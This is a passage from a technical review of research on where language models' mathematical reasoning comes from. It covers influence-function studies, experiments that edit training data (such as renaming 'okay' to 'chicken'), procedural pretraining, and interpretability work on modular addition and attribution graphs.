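For each pair of questions, Ruis and colleagues measured the correlation between the two questions' influence scores across all 5 million documents. Many pairs of the same mathematical type were positively correlated, so a document that strongly influenced one question tended to strongly influence the other. The correlations were strongest for the larger model's slope questions. Most pairs of factual questions, and most pairs of different types, had no such correlation.

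The reported p-values, all below 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the mathematical pairs, are a poor measure of the strength of this relationship, because with 5 million documents a correlation of about 0.0025 would be enough to produce them. The control questions are more informative. They looked like the mathematical questions but stated the answer, as in "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" They mostly showed no correlation, so similar wording cannot explain most of the effect. After looking at individual examples, Ruis and colleagues attribute most of the correlation to the shared procedure and some of it to the format of the written steps.

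Individual documents also usually had less influence per nat on the mathematical responses than on the factual ones, and their influence varied less from question to question. The difference was larger for the 35-billion-parameter model. This would be expected if the models draw on a broad range of documents for mathematics, while the influence on a factual answer depends on whether the sample happens to include the right page.

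For the larger model, the most influential documents accounted for a greater share of the total positive influence on mathematical questions than on factual ones. This was unexpected, because a model that combines many sources should show the opposite. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence over more documents. They also consider noise a possible cause, because the top document for the question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to it.

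For each question, they then searched the 500 most influential documents, or the top 0.01%, for the answer. They used Command R+, a larger Cohere model, to find matches, which they checked by hand. For mathematical questions, they also counted an answer as present if its steps appeared in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. They searched part of the wider sample for answers as well.

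| | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the full answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Documents found with a factual answer | 73, of which 35 in the top 1,000 | 17, of which 15 in the top 1,000 |
| Documents found with the answer to a mathematical step | 43, of which 9 in the top 1,000 | 7, of which 4 in the top 1,000 |
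| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The 7.4% represents two questions. Two out of 40 would be 5%, so the percentage seems to exclude some questions. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened, which probably explains why the answers to them turned up less often than the answers to the smaller model's questions.

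Two documents show the difference between facts and mathematics. A list of trivia questions that gives the height of Mount Everest ranked first for the question about the tallest mountain, but it was in the top 10 for only 4 of the 40 factual questions. A sheet of worked exercises on the order of operations ranked second for (5 − 3) × 12. It contains the expression 5 − 3, but it was also in the top 10 for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, most of which presumably don't involve that subtraction. It seems to help the model mainly by showing how to work through such problems.

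The slope questions provide the clearest evidence of this kind. To find a slope, one divides the difference in height by the horizontal distance:

slope = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

Among the top 100 documents for these questions, Ruis and colleagues found 7 that carry out this calculation in computer code and 13 that present it as an equation. One is a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line through two points, and another is a multiple-choice question with the formula as the correct option. Such documents can show how to do the calculation without mentioning the points in the question. They appeared 38 times in the smaller model's top-100 lists and 51 times in the larger model's.

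Code also influenced the other mathematical tasks. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites best known for programming, were ten times as common at the top of the mathematical rankings as in the pretraining data, and other sources of code were about twice as common. But code was similarly overrepresented at the bottom of the rankings, among the documents that made the responses less likely. Code therefore matters for these answers, but adding more of it might not improve a model's mathematics.

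### Procedures and common numbers

In an earlier study, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, Razeghi and colleagues (2022) found that language models do better at arithmetic when the numbers in a problem are common in their pretraining data. Like GPT-4's results on common cipher shifts, this suggests that the models rely partly on memory of examples they have seen.

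The two findings are compatible, because a model can follow a general procedure while recalling some of the steps. To find a slope, it might learn from a few documents to subtract twice and divide once, yet get 47 − 28 right only because that subtraction, or many close to it, appeared in its training text. It would then write out the right method for any two points but make more mistakes with unusual numbers. Ruis and colleagues could not have seen this effect, since they chose tasks the models already did well and did not compare common numbers with rare ones. They say their results do not rule out brittle reasoning that depends on the statistics of the pretraining data.

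A model could do better on common numbers because it has had more chances to memorize particular sums, or because it has had more practice applying a general method to those numbers. Counting how often numbers appear cannot distinguish between these explanations, and neither can a list of influential documents.

### Could the important documents be missing?

The most serious limitation is that Ruis and colleagues ranked only a small sample of the pretraining data. They discuss the possibility that the models rely on documents so rare that the sample missed them. This would reverse their conclusion, because the procedural documents would then be only the most influential in a relatively unimportant set, and the documents with the answers would be elsewhere in the data.

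This could easily happen with rare documents. Suppose the sample contains one in every thousand documents, and 20 documents in the full data contain the solution to a problem. The chance that the sample includes any of those 20 is only about 2%.

Ruis and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely. They argue that the influential documents are clearly relevant to the questions, that influence is correlated across questions of the same type, and that the control questions do not produce the same results. The sample also contains answers to many of the steps, although the documents with those answers often rank low. For the smaller model, they found such answers outside the top 500 for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. They also find it implausible that a model would need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

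The reply is convincing against the idea that the models retrieve whole solutions. Few documents can contain the slope of the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47), yet the models solve most problems of this kind. The reply is less convincing about the individual steps. Ruis and colleagues found a complete answer outside the top 500 for only one arithmetic question, so they had almost no chance to observe a full solution that was available but had little influence. For the larger model, 4 of the 7 documents with the answer to a step were in the top 1,000, which is weak evidence that such documents are unimportant. The evidence that the models have a general method for choosing the steps is stronger than the evidence that they have one for carrying them out.

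The scores are also limited because EK-FAC covers only the network's feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, and treats the attention pattern as fixed. The ranking could therefore miss any documents that mainly helped the model learn to copy numbers from the question into the written calculation.

Ruis and colleagues scored the documents using the base models, but the responses came from versions that Cohere had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They did not rank the fine-tuning data, arguing that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing abilities. But if that data included worked slope problems, it could have shaped the written solutions more than any of the 5 million documents. The study also covers only three kinds of school mathematics, and its results may not hold for longer proofs or for reasoning outside mathematics.

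### Removing influential data and training again

All of these conclusions assume that documents with high scores affect the model's answers. Ruis and colleagues tested this on fine-tuning data, where retraining was practical. They fine-tuned an older 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on 8,000 reading-comprehension questions, some of which involve counting or arithmetic. When they removed the 2,000 most influential examples and retrained, accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% when they removed 2,000 at random. On a set of multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 74% after they removed the 2,500 most influential of 10,000 examples and 81% after they removed 2,500 at random.

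The scores therefore picked out examples that affected accuracy, at least on the 50 questions for which Ruis and colleagues calculated them. A simpler method that compares gradients without the Hessian also did better than chance, with accuracies of 43% and 79%. These results are encouraging, but fine-tuning on a few thousand similar examples is much simpler than pretraining. Ruis and colleagues did not repeat the test on pretraining data because of the cost.

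Sindlinger and colleagues carried out a test on pretraining with smaller models. They wanted to know whether influence functions find the right sentences when the researchers already know which ones those should be. The method has three steps:

1. Choose something a model can learn, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and separate the training sentences that contain it from all the others.
2. Train one model on all the sentences and another without the selected ones. Keep only the test questions that the full model gets right and the other model gets wrong, since the full model probably learned these from the selected sentences.
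3. Rank the training sentences by influence and count how many of the top 10 are among the selected ones.

The models used the architecture of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three versions of the influence function: one without a Hessian, TrackStar, and K-FAC, a slightly simpler form of the method Ruis's team used. For each test, they ranked training sentences by their influence on a correct sentence minus their influence on an incorrect one. The table gives the best result from any version, with a simple keyword search for comparison.

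| What the model learned | Example | Best share of correct sentences in the top 10 | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with certain quantity words | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | At most 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | At most 51% | Worse |
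| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, from a general collection of text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 26% | Worse |

K-FAC was the best version of influence functions for grammar and close to the best for facts. But its success depended heavily on what the model had learned, and a keyword search found all the reflexive pronouns that influence functions mostly missed. For reflexives and for words that need a negative, the method also had to compare the correct sentence with an incorrect one. Ruis's team ranked documents by their influence on the model's response without comparing it with an incorrect alternative, so their rankings may mix documents that teach the procedure with documents that only make the wording more likely.

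Another reason for caution is that Ruis's team saved memory by compressing the gradients for their questions and processing them together. Sindlinger and colleagues compared a similar shortcut with other ways of applying K-FAC on a small set of questions and found rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75. The shortcut trailed the best method at finding the right sentences by at most six percentage points. Two versions can therefore do about equally well on average and still disagree about which sentences matter.

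### What the other influential sentences were

In the grammar tests, most of the highly ranked sentences outside the selected set had some connection with the pattern, so they were not necessarily mistakes. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, contains no reflexive pronoun but could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For words that need a negative, the top 10 included sentences that had a negative or one of these words, but not both.

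The connections were looser for facts. Among the top 10 sentences for the Wikipedia model under K-FAC, 66% mentioned only one of the two things the fact relates, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to their method of scaling the scores, which gives more weight to a single name in a very short text. Other sentences had the right phrase, such as "capital of", but with a different country or none.

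Some of these sentences may have helped the model, and some may be noise. Dai and colleagues tested this for grammar by removing influential sentences from the training data. They trained five small models on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside every sentence that their rules identified as a direct example and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest. They then retrained the models without these sentences. As a control, they removed the same number of random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies.

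Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 patterns and in all five models. The average extra loss for a pattern ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also reduced accuracy more than removing sentences that shared vocabulary with the test questions. Removing the sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by only 0.3 points.

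Dai and colleagues show that sentences can matter even when they do not contain what the model is learning. This makes the low shares in the other study less worrying and supports the idea that a model can learn a method from documents that never mention the question. But it also weakens the common practice of checking influence scores by reading the top documents and judging whether they look relevant, because a reader would probably not have chosen most of these 60,000 sentences. The formula for a slope may be important to the model's answer, or it may just be the influential document that people recognize most easily.

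Neither study tested reasoning, and the design used by Sindlinger and colleagues would be difficult to apply to it. They chose patterns and facts that a model plausibly learns from particular sentences, and even then, removing the sentences that support a fact often did not stop the model from producing it. With the Wikipedia data, accuracy on the supported facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Subtraction appears in invoices, sports reports, recipes and programs, so any filter that removed it completely would also remove much else. Explanations of slopes are easier to remove, but a model might still work out the formula from other geometry.

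Influence scores have had some practical success with reasoning after pretraining. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* applied them to worked solutions used for fine-tuning and found that difficult mathematics problems helped with both mathematics and coding, while easy coding tasks helped most with coding. Changing the mix of difficulties to match these findings raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10% to 20% on AIME 2024 and from 33.8% to 35.3% on a coding benchmark. The first gain is about three more correct answers out of 30, and the second is small. Still, this kind of test uses the scores to change the training data, rather than only to rank it.

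### Influence at different points in training

A document's effect may also depend on when it appears in training. The usual formula uses only the finished model, so it treats documents from the first and last days of training the same way. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, used saved copies of the Pythia models, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, to study how influence changes during training.

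They define a training example's influence as how much it reduces the squared distance between the current weights and the final ones. If a model had a single weight that started at 0 and ended at 10, an example that moved it from 0 to 1 would reduce the squared distance from 100 to 81 and score 19. An example that moved it away from 10 would get a negative score.

Texts about literature tended to move the models more directly towards their final weights early in training, and texts about science and technology did so later. The pattern was broadly the same across model sizes and data orderings. This is consistent with the idea that a model learns general features of language before it benefits much from technical material, but the measure does not identify what the model learned from either. A text that moves a model towards its final weights also may not improve its reasoning, because those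 weights serve every other task too. The early results are less certain because Nishida and colleagues had to estimate each example's effect from occasional saved copies of the model. In a check on the smallest model, the correlation between these estimates and the exact values was 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late.

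## Editing the training data to see whether reasoning changes

Researchers can change the training data, train again and compare the two models, rather than estimate a document's influence. This measures the difference directly, without assumptions about the curvature of the loss or judgments about whether a document looks relevant. If both runs start from the same weights and otherwise use the same documents in the same order, the edit is the only planned difference between them.

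Changing a word can also reveal more than removing a document. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported a fact, the model often produced the fact anyway, presumably because it had learned it from other text. An edit can create an association that appears nowhere else in the data. If the retrained model shows that association, it almost certainly learned it from the edited text.

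Repeating all of pretraining for such a test is usually too expensive, but repeating a later stage can be affordable if the developers have released their data, settings and intermediate models. The Allen Institute for AI released these for Olmo 3, and Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) used the release in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* to study how the first words of an answer affect the reasoning that follows.

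### Two tokens that start a solution

A base model continues text, so the way an answer begins affects what comes next. For a problem x, the probability of an opening c followed by a continuation y is

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

The first factor is how likely the model is to produce the opening, and the second is how likely it is to then continue in a particular way. Wang and colleagues studied the second by supplying the opening themselves and letting the model write the rest. They use the term "token cue" for an opening that changes how the model continues.

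They searched for cues without using any correct answers:

1. Find the 20 openings of one or two tokens that the base model is most likely to produce, averaged over 30 mathematics problems.
2. Sample 16 continuations of each opening for each problem, and collect the final answers.
3. Discard any opening that leaves many more problems without an answer than usual.
4. Choose the opening whose answers agree most, as measured by entropy. If all 16 answers are the same, the entropy is 0 bits. If they split evenly between two answers, it is 1 bit.

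Agreement worked well here, although it doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model can make the same mistake 16 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the method chose a full stop and a blank line, which count as one token, followed by "Okay". In a wider search of 500 openings, the best was only 1.1 percentage points more accurate than this one.

In one test problem, 834 students take music, which is two-thirds of a school, and the model has to find the total number of students. When its response began with "Answer", the model immediately gave the wrong total, 1,002. When the response began with "Okay", the model restated the problem, worked through it and reached the correct total, 1,251.

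The next table compares the pass@1 scores of the base model and a version that the Allen Institute trained with reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning it first. AMC 23 and the AIME sets come from American mathematics competitions, and HumanEval tests coding.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with the cue | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% |
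| HumanEval | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% |
| AMC 23 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7% | 36.5% | 41.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% |

On the first three benchmarks, a cue of two fixed tokens did at least as well as RL. On the four sets of competition problems, RL did better, and the cue achieved about half to four-fifths of RL's gain. With Qwen3-14B, the cue "Alright," raised accuracy on MATH500 from 72.2% to 86.6%, compared with 86.8% after RL, and roughly matched RL on the competition problems. However, Wang and colleagues trained that RL model themselves, for only 300 steps on 7,500 problems, so it may not show what longer training could add.

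The cue mostly makes Olmo-3-7B succeed more often on problems it could already solve. The model solved 94.0% of the MATH500 problems at least once in 16 attempts without the cue, and 95.4% with it. Longer answers explain only part of the improvement. The cue raised the average length from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings produced answers twice that long and scored below the model with no cue. Ten random openings scored between 27% and 47%.

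In a 300-step run on Olmo-3-7B, RL also raised the probability of opening with the cue from 0.14 to 0.65. To find out how much the opening mattered, Wang and colleagues had either the base model or the RL-trained model begin each MATH500 answer and the other finish it. When the RL-trained model wrote the opening and the base model continued, accuracy was 77.7%, slightly above the 75.1% the RL-trained model scored alone. With the roles reversed, accuracy was 43.7%.

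This is strong evidence that RL mainly selects a way of starting a response, at least on these problems. The swap doesn't explain RL's lead on AIME, because Wang and colleagues ran it only on MATH500, where the cue and RL already score about the same.

### From "okay" to "chicken"

Olmo 3's mid-training data contain 148,607 synthetic reasoning traces, and "Okay" is the first word of 82.5% of them. This suggests where the cue gets its effect, but the two could be unrelated. Wang and colleagues therefore went back to the model as it was at the end of pretraining and repeated a shortened mid-training, with 10 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, on three versions of the data:

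- The base mix is the original text.
- The rename mix replaces "okay" with "chicken" everywhere.
- The redirect mix starts from the rename mix and also replaces the label "Question:" with "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in short question-and-answer documents.

They then tested each model on MATH500 with different opening words after the blank line.

| Opening | Base mix | Rename mix | Redirect mix |
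|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Okay | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| Chicken | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| Hmm | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |
| Alright | 30.9% | 37.8% | 40.1% |

After the rename, "Chicken" worked about as well as "Okay". For example, when asked to factor ab + 5b + 2a + 10, the base-mix model continued "Chicken" with an invented puzzle about chicken nuggets, while the rename-mix model added a comma, grouped the terms and found (a + 5)(b + 2).

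The redirect had the opposite effect on "Okay". When the answer to the same factoring problem began with that word, the model instead wrote and answered a new question about an unrelated equation. It could still solve the original problem when the answer began with "Chicken", so the edit had not removed its ability to factor.

The rename-mix model's new association between "chicken" and "okay" depended on where "chicken" appeared in a sentence. When a paragraph about dinner contained a new sentence beginning with "Chicken", the model continued as if someone had said "okay" and was going to fetch a coat. But it still completed "A chicken is a" with a description of a bird. This pattern fits the edit, because "okay" often starts a sentence and rarely appears where an animal's name would.

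The effect also appeared in longer training and in another model. After the full 100 billion tokens, accuracy with "Chicken" was 76.9%, compared with 18.2% for a model trained on unedited data. In SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, reasoning traces made up only 0.55% of the tokens in the training stage that Wang and colleagues repeated. Changing about 1,500 openings in those traces raised accuracy with "Chicken" from 1.1% to 11.7%. When traces made up 10% of the tokens, accuracy rose from 1.4% to 25.8%. Replacing "alright" with "duck" produced a similar pattern in both models.

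In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, throughout the 10-billion-token mix. They then told the model to "Think duck duck goose" and supplied no opening words. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 6.4% to 16.5% with the new phrase and from 12.2% to 14.9% with "Think step by step". On GSM8K, it rose from 4.2% to 18.8% with the new phrase and from 9.5% to 16.0% with the old one.

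This experiment shows that a phrase that doesn't describe a method can have a similar effect to "step by step" if it replaces those words in the training data. The model therefore may not need to understand "step by step" as a description of a method for the phrase to work. The experiment doesn't show that meaning is irrelevant to instructions in general, because the model still learned from the surrounding text how people use the phrase.

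### Results that the traces do not explain

When Wang and colleagues supplied the word "Okay", the model continued much as it had before the rename, even though the word no longer appeared anywhere in the mid-training data. The rename did stop the model from choosing "Okay" itself, as the word's probability after the blank line fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005.

A likely reason is that "Okay" already improved accuracy at the end of pretraining, before the model had seen the mid-training traces. Mid-training made this advantage larger. Some of the effect must therefore come from earlier text, which Wang and colleagues did not edit. That text might be ordinary writing in which people think aloud, or it might include solutions on the web written by other models. This experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, so it can't settle whether next-token prediction on human text is enough to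 produce human-like reasoning.

The effect of "Hmm" is also hard to explain by how often it opens a trace. Only 13 of the 148,607 traces begin with it, yet it worked as well as "Okay". It may be common inside the traces, since it appears partway through some of the model's solutions, or the model may treat words that people use while thinking as roughly interchangeable. "Chicken" shows that repeatedly pairing a word with reasoning is enough to make it a cue, but "Hmm" suggests that a word can become a cue without often opening a trace.

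Accuracy without a cue also rose after the rename, from 13.8% to 23.3%, and Wang and colleagues don't know why. Both edited models more often began by working out a solution, which may have helped. The rename also added six or seven points to accuracy with "Okay", "Hmm" and "Alright", so something about the edited run improved accuracy in general. The reported margins of error cover only variation between sampled answers, not between training runs, so small differences between the models deserve little weight. The 35-point gain for "Chicken" is large enough to trust despite this, but the gain of about 10 points for "duck duck goose" is less certain. The change in ranking is better evidence for that edit, because the new phrase went from well behind the old phrase to slightly ahead of it.

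Some models had no useful cue. Llama-3.1-8B usually failed to give a recognizable answer, and its accuracy was 2.0% with "Okay" and 0.5% without it. When the prompt included four worked examples, its accuracy was 15.3% with "Okay" and 18.7% without a cue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had received extra training on mathematical text, already wrote out solutions without a cue, so the best cues added only two or three points. Wang and colleagues suggest that such differences reflect the reasoning data in each model's training. That is plausible, but they tested it only in models whose training included synthetic traces, and they acknowledge that the repeated openings in those traces may make cues unusually strong. They also compared cues only with RL applied directly to a base model, and longer, multi-stage post-training may add abilities that no cue can bring out.

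The position of the cue also mattered. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of an answer gave about 70% accuracy, but inserting it at the start of any of the next four gave 23% to 30%, below the 38% the model scored without it. A cue seems to help the model start writing a kind of text it has learned to continue, and it is much less useful once the model has started another kind.

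### Adding worked solutions to pretraining

To learn whether worked solutions improve reasoning, researchers can train otherwise similar models with and without them. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) did this at an unusually large scale in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, training four models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. One model received only general text, mathematics and code. For the other three, 20% of the tokens were reasoning data in the form of questions and answers.

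The reasoning data came from a large, varied collection of uneven quality, a much smaller set of long, carefully chosen solutions, or both. Akter and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on the small set. The table gives average scores across mathematics, science, coding and other tests. The tests after fine-tuning were harder, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
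|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 29.9% |
| Small set of long solutions | 55.0% | 37.3% |
| Large, varied collection | 64.1% | 46.7% |
| Both | 64.1% | 51.0% |

Variety helped most during pretraining. Adding the long solutions to the varied collection made no difference at first, but it raised scores by about four points after fine-tuning. After RL, the model that had received both kinds of data was still ahead of the model that had received neither, averaging 56.7% against 37.9%. On AIME 2024 they scored 45.2% and 12.3%.

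Akter and colleagues conclude that later training cannot make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. Their main evidence is that the model pretrained without such data reached only 34.0% when they doubled its fine-tuning data, still below the weakest of the other three models. But the reasoning data in pretraining came to 200 billion tokens (20% of a trillion). The doubled fine-tuning used about 9.6 million examples, which would have to average more than 20,000 tokens each to match that amount. The experiment shows that a great deal of reasoning data in pretraining helps and that the benefit lasts, but not that the same amount would have failed if it had come later.

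The study also can't separate reasoning skill from the knowledge in the added data. After RL, the two models differed by 32 points on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects, but by only 9 points on the word problems of GSM8K. Some of the benefit may therefore come from knowledge, or from practice with test-style questions.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, separated knowing facts from using them by building an artificial world with 64 entities and 8 relations. This world is like a set of 64 rooms, each with 8 coloured doors. One fact might be that the red door in room 5 leads to room 12. A reasoning problem is to find the final room, given a starting room and a sequence of door colours.

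The training data included atomic examples, which required only the first move as an answer and together covered all 512 facts. It also included reasoning traces, which listed every room along the way, but Huang and colleagues left some facts out of all the traces. They then tested a one-layer transformer on routes that required at least one of these omitted facts, which had appeared in training only by themselves and never as part of a chain.

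A mixture of the two kinds of data did better on these routes than either kind alone. The best share of atomic examples generally increased as the routes grew longer. This surprised Huang and colleagues, since longer chains might seem to require more practice with chains. They attribute it to long traces using up more of a fixed training budget, which leaves less for learning the individual facts. The best share of atomic examples generally fell when more facts were missing from the traces. The pattern had exceptions at lengths of three and four steps, where several mixtures did almost equally well.

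They derived the same two trends mathematically for a simplified model. They report that the best mixture in experiments with ordinary language also depended on the length and coverage of the reasoning data. The exact proportions from such a small world are unlikely to carry over to large models. The more useful result is that a model can learn to use a fact in a chain without seeing it in a worked solution, provided it has seen other facts used that way. This supports Ruis and colleagues' idea, based on influence scores, that models learn procedures from some documents and apply them to material from others.

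### Pretraining on brackets and sorted lists

Worked solutions by other models may pass on what those models gained through RL. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using sequences generated by very simple programs. Some were strings of correctly nested brackets. Others showed a list followed by the same list in order, in reverse or without its repeated items. The sequences contained no facts about the world, and the models learned them by ordinary next-token prediction before training on other data.

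Jiang and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on one kind of sequence and then on a simple task. In one task, a model received 30 marker-value pairs, followed by one of the markers, and had to return the matching value. Models trained only on the task were about 10% accurate, while those first trained on nested brackets were 98% accurate. This makes sense because predicting a closing bracket requires finding the opening bracket it matches, which may be much earlier in the text.

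As a control, they shuffled the tokens within each sequence of the best-performing kind. This kept the frequency of each symbol but removed the pattern, and the benefit disappeared. The benefits also depended on the task. Training on lists with the repeats removed raised sorting accuracy from 82.7% to 93.5% but lowered accuracy on addition with the digits reversed from 76.4% to 44.6%.

Jiang and colleagues then trained larger models on a small amount of procedural data before training them on ordinary data, which was web text from C4, computer code or written mathematics. They measured how much of the ordinary data the models needed to reach their usual loss.

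| Ordinary data | Procedural tokens added first | Share of the ordinary data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 2.1 million | 55% |
| Code | 2.1 million | 67% |
| Mathematics | 10.4 million | 86% |

These are large savings, since 2.1 million tokens are only about 0.3% of the web text. More procedural data was not always better. The improvement also appeared in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. A lower loss doesn't by itself mean better reasoning, but procedural training also improved results on other tests. On a set of short programming problems, a 124-million-parameter model solved some after procedural training, while the same model without it solved none in up to 80 attempts.

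These results are evidence that models can learn procedures through next-token prediction. They don't meet the strict reading of "next-token prediction alone", because people did not write the bracket strings. But no reasoning model wrote them either, so the gain must come from the patterns in the strings.

To find where the benefit was stored, Jiang and colleagues kept only some of the trained layers and reset the others to random values. Keeping the attention layers helped most for code, while keeping the feed-forward layers helped most for ordinary language. Keeping fewer trained layers sometimes worked far better than keeping them all. After training on lists without repeats, a model scored 18.9% on the marker task with all its trained layers, but 88.9% with only the attention layers. Making attention more concentrated did not reproduce the benefit, and neither did giving the weights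 the right sizes in a scrambled order, so they ruled out both explanations. They did not determine what the useful layers compute.

The other experiments also leave open how the model does the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues can explain why a model works through the problem about music students instead of guessing, and they can transfer that effect to another word by changing the data. But to get from 834 to 1,251, the model has to halve 834 and multiply the result by three. It might recall that half of 834 is 417 or calculate it digit by digit, and the edits would have the same effect either way.

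## How a model adds two numbers, seen from the inside

The same uncertainty applies to any sum. Suppose the training text contains 36 + 58, 35 + 59 and 37 + 59, but not 36 + 59. One model might store every sum in the text and answer a new problem by copying the answer to a similar one. Another might add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

| Problem | In the training text? | Table of stored sums | Adding with a carry |
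|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 58 | Yes | 94 | 94 |
| 35 + 59 | Yes | 94 | 94 |
| 37 + 59 | Yes | 96 | 96 |
| 36 + 59 | No | 94 or 96 | 95 |

The two procedures do equally well on the training text and differ only on new problems. Even a new problem would not distinguish carrying from starting at 36 and counting up 59 steps, because both always give the right answer. When a network produces a sum in one pass, without writing any steps, the most direct way to find its procedure is to examine its components.

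The network's training data, design and random starting weights together determine what it learns, so the data are only part of the explanation.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed this with modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero at a fixed limit, much as the hours do on a clock. They used 59 numbers, which allow only 3,481 different problems, and trained small transformers that reached perfect accuracy on problems held out of training. Many of these networks placed the numbers around a circle, but they did not all use the circle in the same way. An ordinary clock face, with 30 degrees between neighbouring hours, shows the two main procedures:

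- The Clock procedure adds angles. For 10 + 3, it adds 300 degrees and 90 degrees to get 390, which points in the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.
- The Pizza procedure finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For every pair that adds up to 1, such as 10 and 3 or 12 and 1, this point lies on the same line through the centre. Identifying the line gives the answer.

The Pizza procedure has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The halfway point is the centre both for 1 and 7 and for 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The weakness also appears in the scores that the two procedures give to a possible answer c:

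Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between one number and the next. Both scores are highest for the correct answer, but the Pizza score shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to identify each network's procedure. When they isolated a single circle in a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores and the Clock formula about 75%. A standard transformer behaved like a Clock. The two networks probably differ because adding angles requires multiplication, which attention can perform, while the Pizza procedure needs only absolute values, which feed-forward layers can easily compute. As the researchers gradually strengthened attention, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock.

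Other networks used neither procedure. Only about a third of the one-layer networks met the researchers' criterion for arranging the numbers in a circle, and some of the rest placed them along a line or a more complicated curve. All of the networks performed the same task with perfect accuracy.

Clock and Pizza can count as one procedure or two, depending on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each group of neurons in the networks narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and together the groups single out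 one. If this is right, we may be able to infer more from the task about the general strategy than about how a particular network carries it out.

### Features and attribution graphs

A commercial language model is far larger than these networks, and addition is a tiny part of what it does. In March 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two papers on tracing a model's computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it in case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

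Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore looked for features, which are directions in the model's activations that represent something identifiable, such as a number ending in 6. To find them, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the original layers' outputs while keeping the number of active features low. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token.

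Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that this helps because a transcoder that worked on one layer at a time would tend to find a separate copy of the same feature at each layer, which would clutter any diagram of the computation.

That diagram, an attribution graph, shows how the features active on one prompt lead to one output token. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, along with error nodes for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. Arrows connect the nodes, and each arrow has a strength:

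contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

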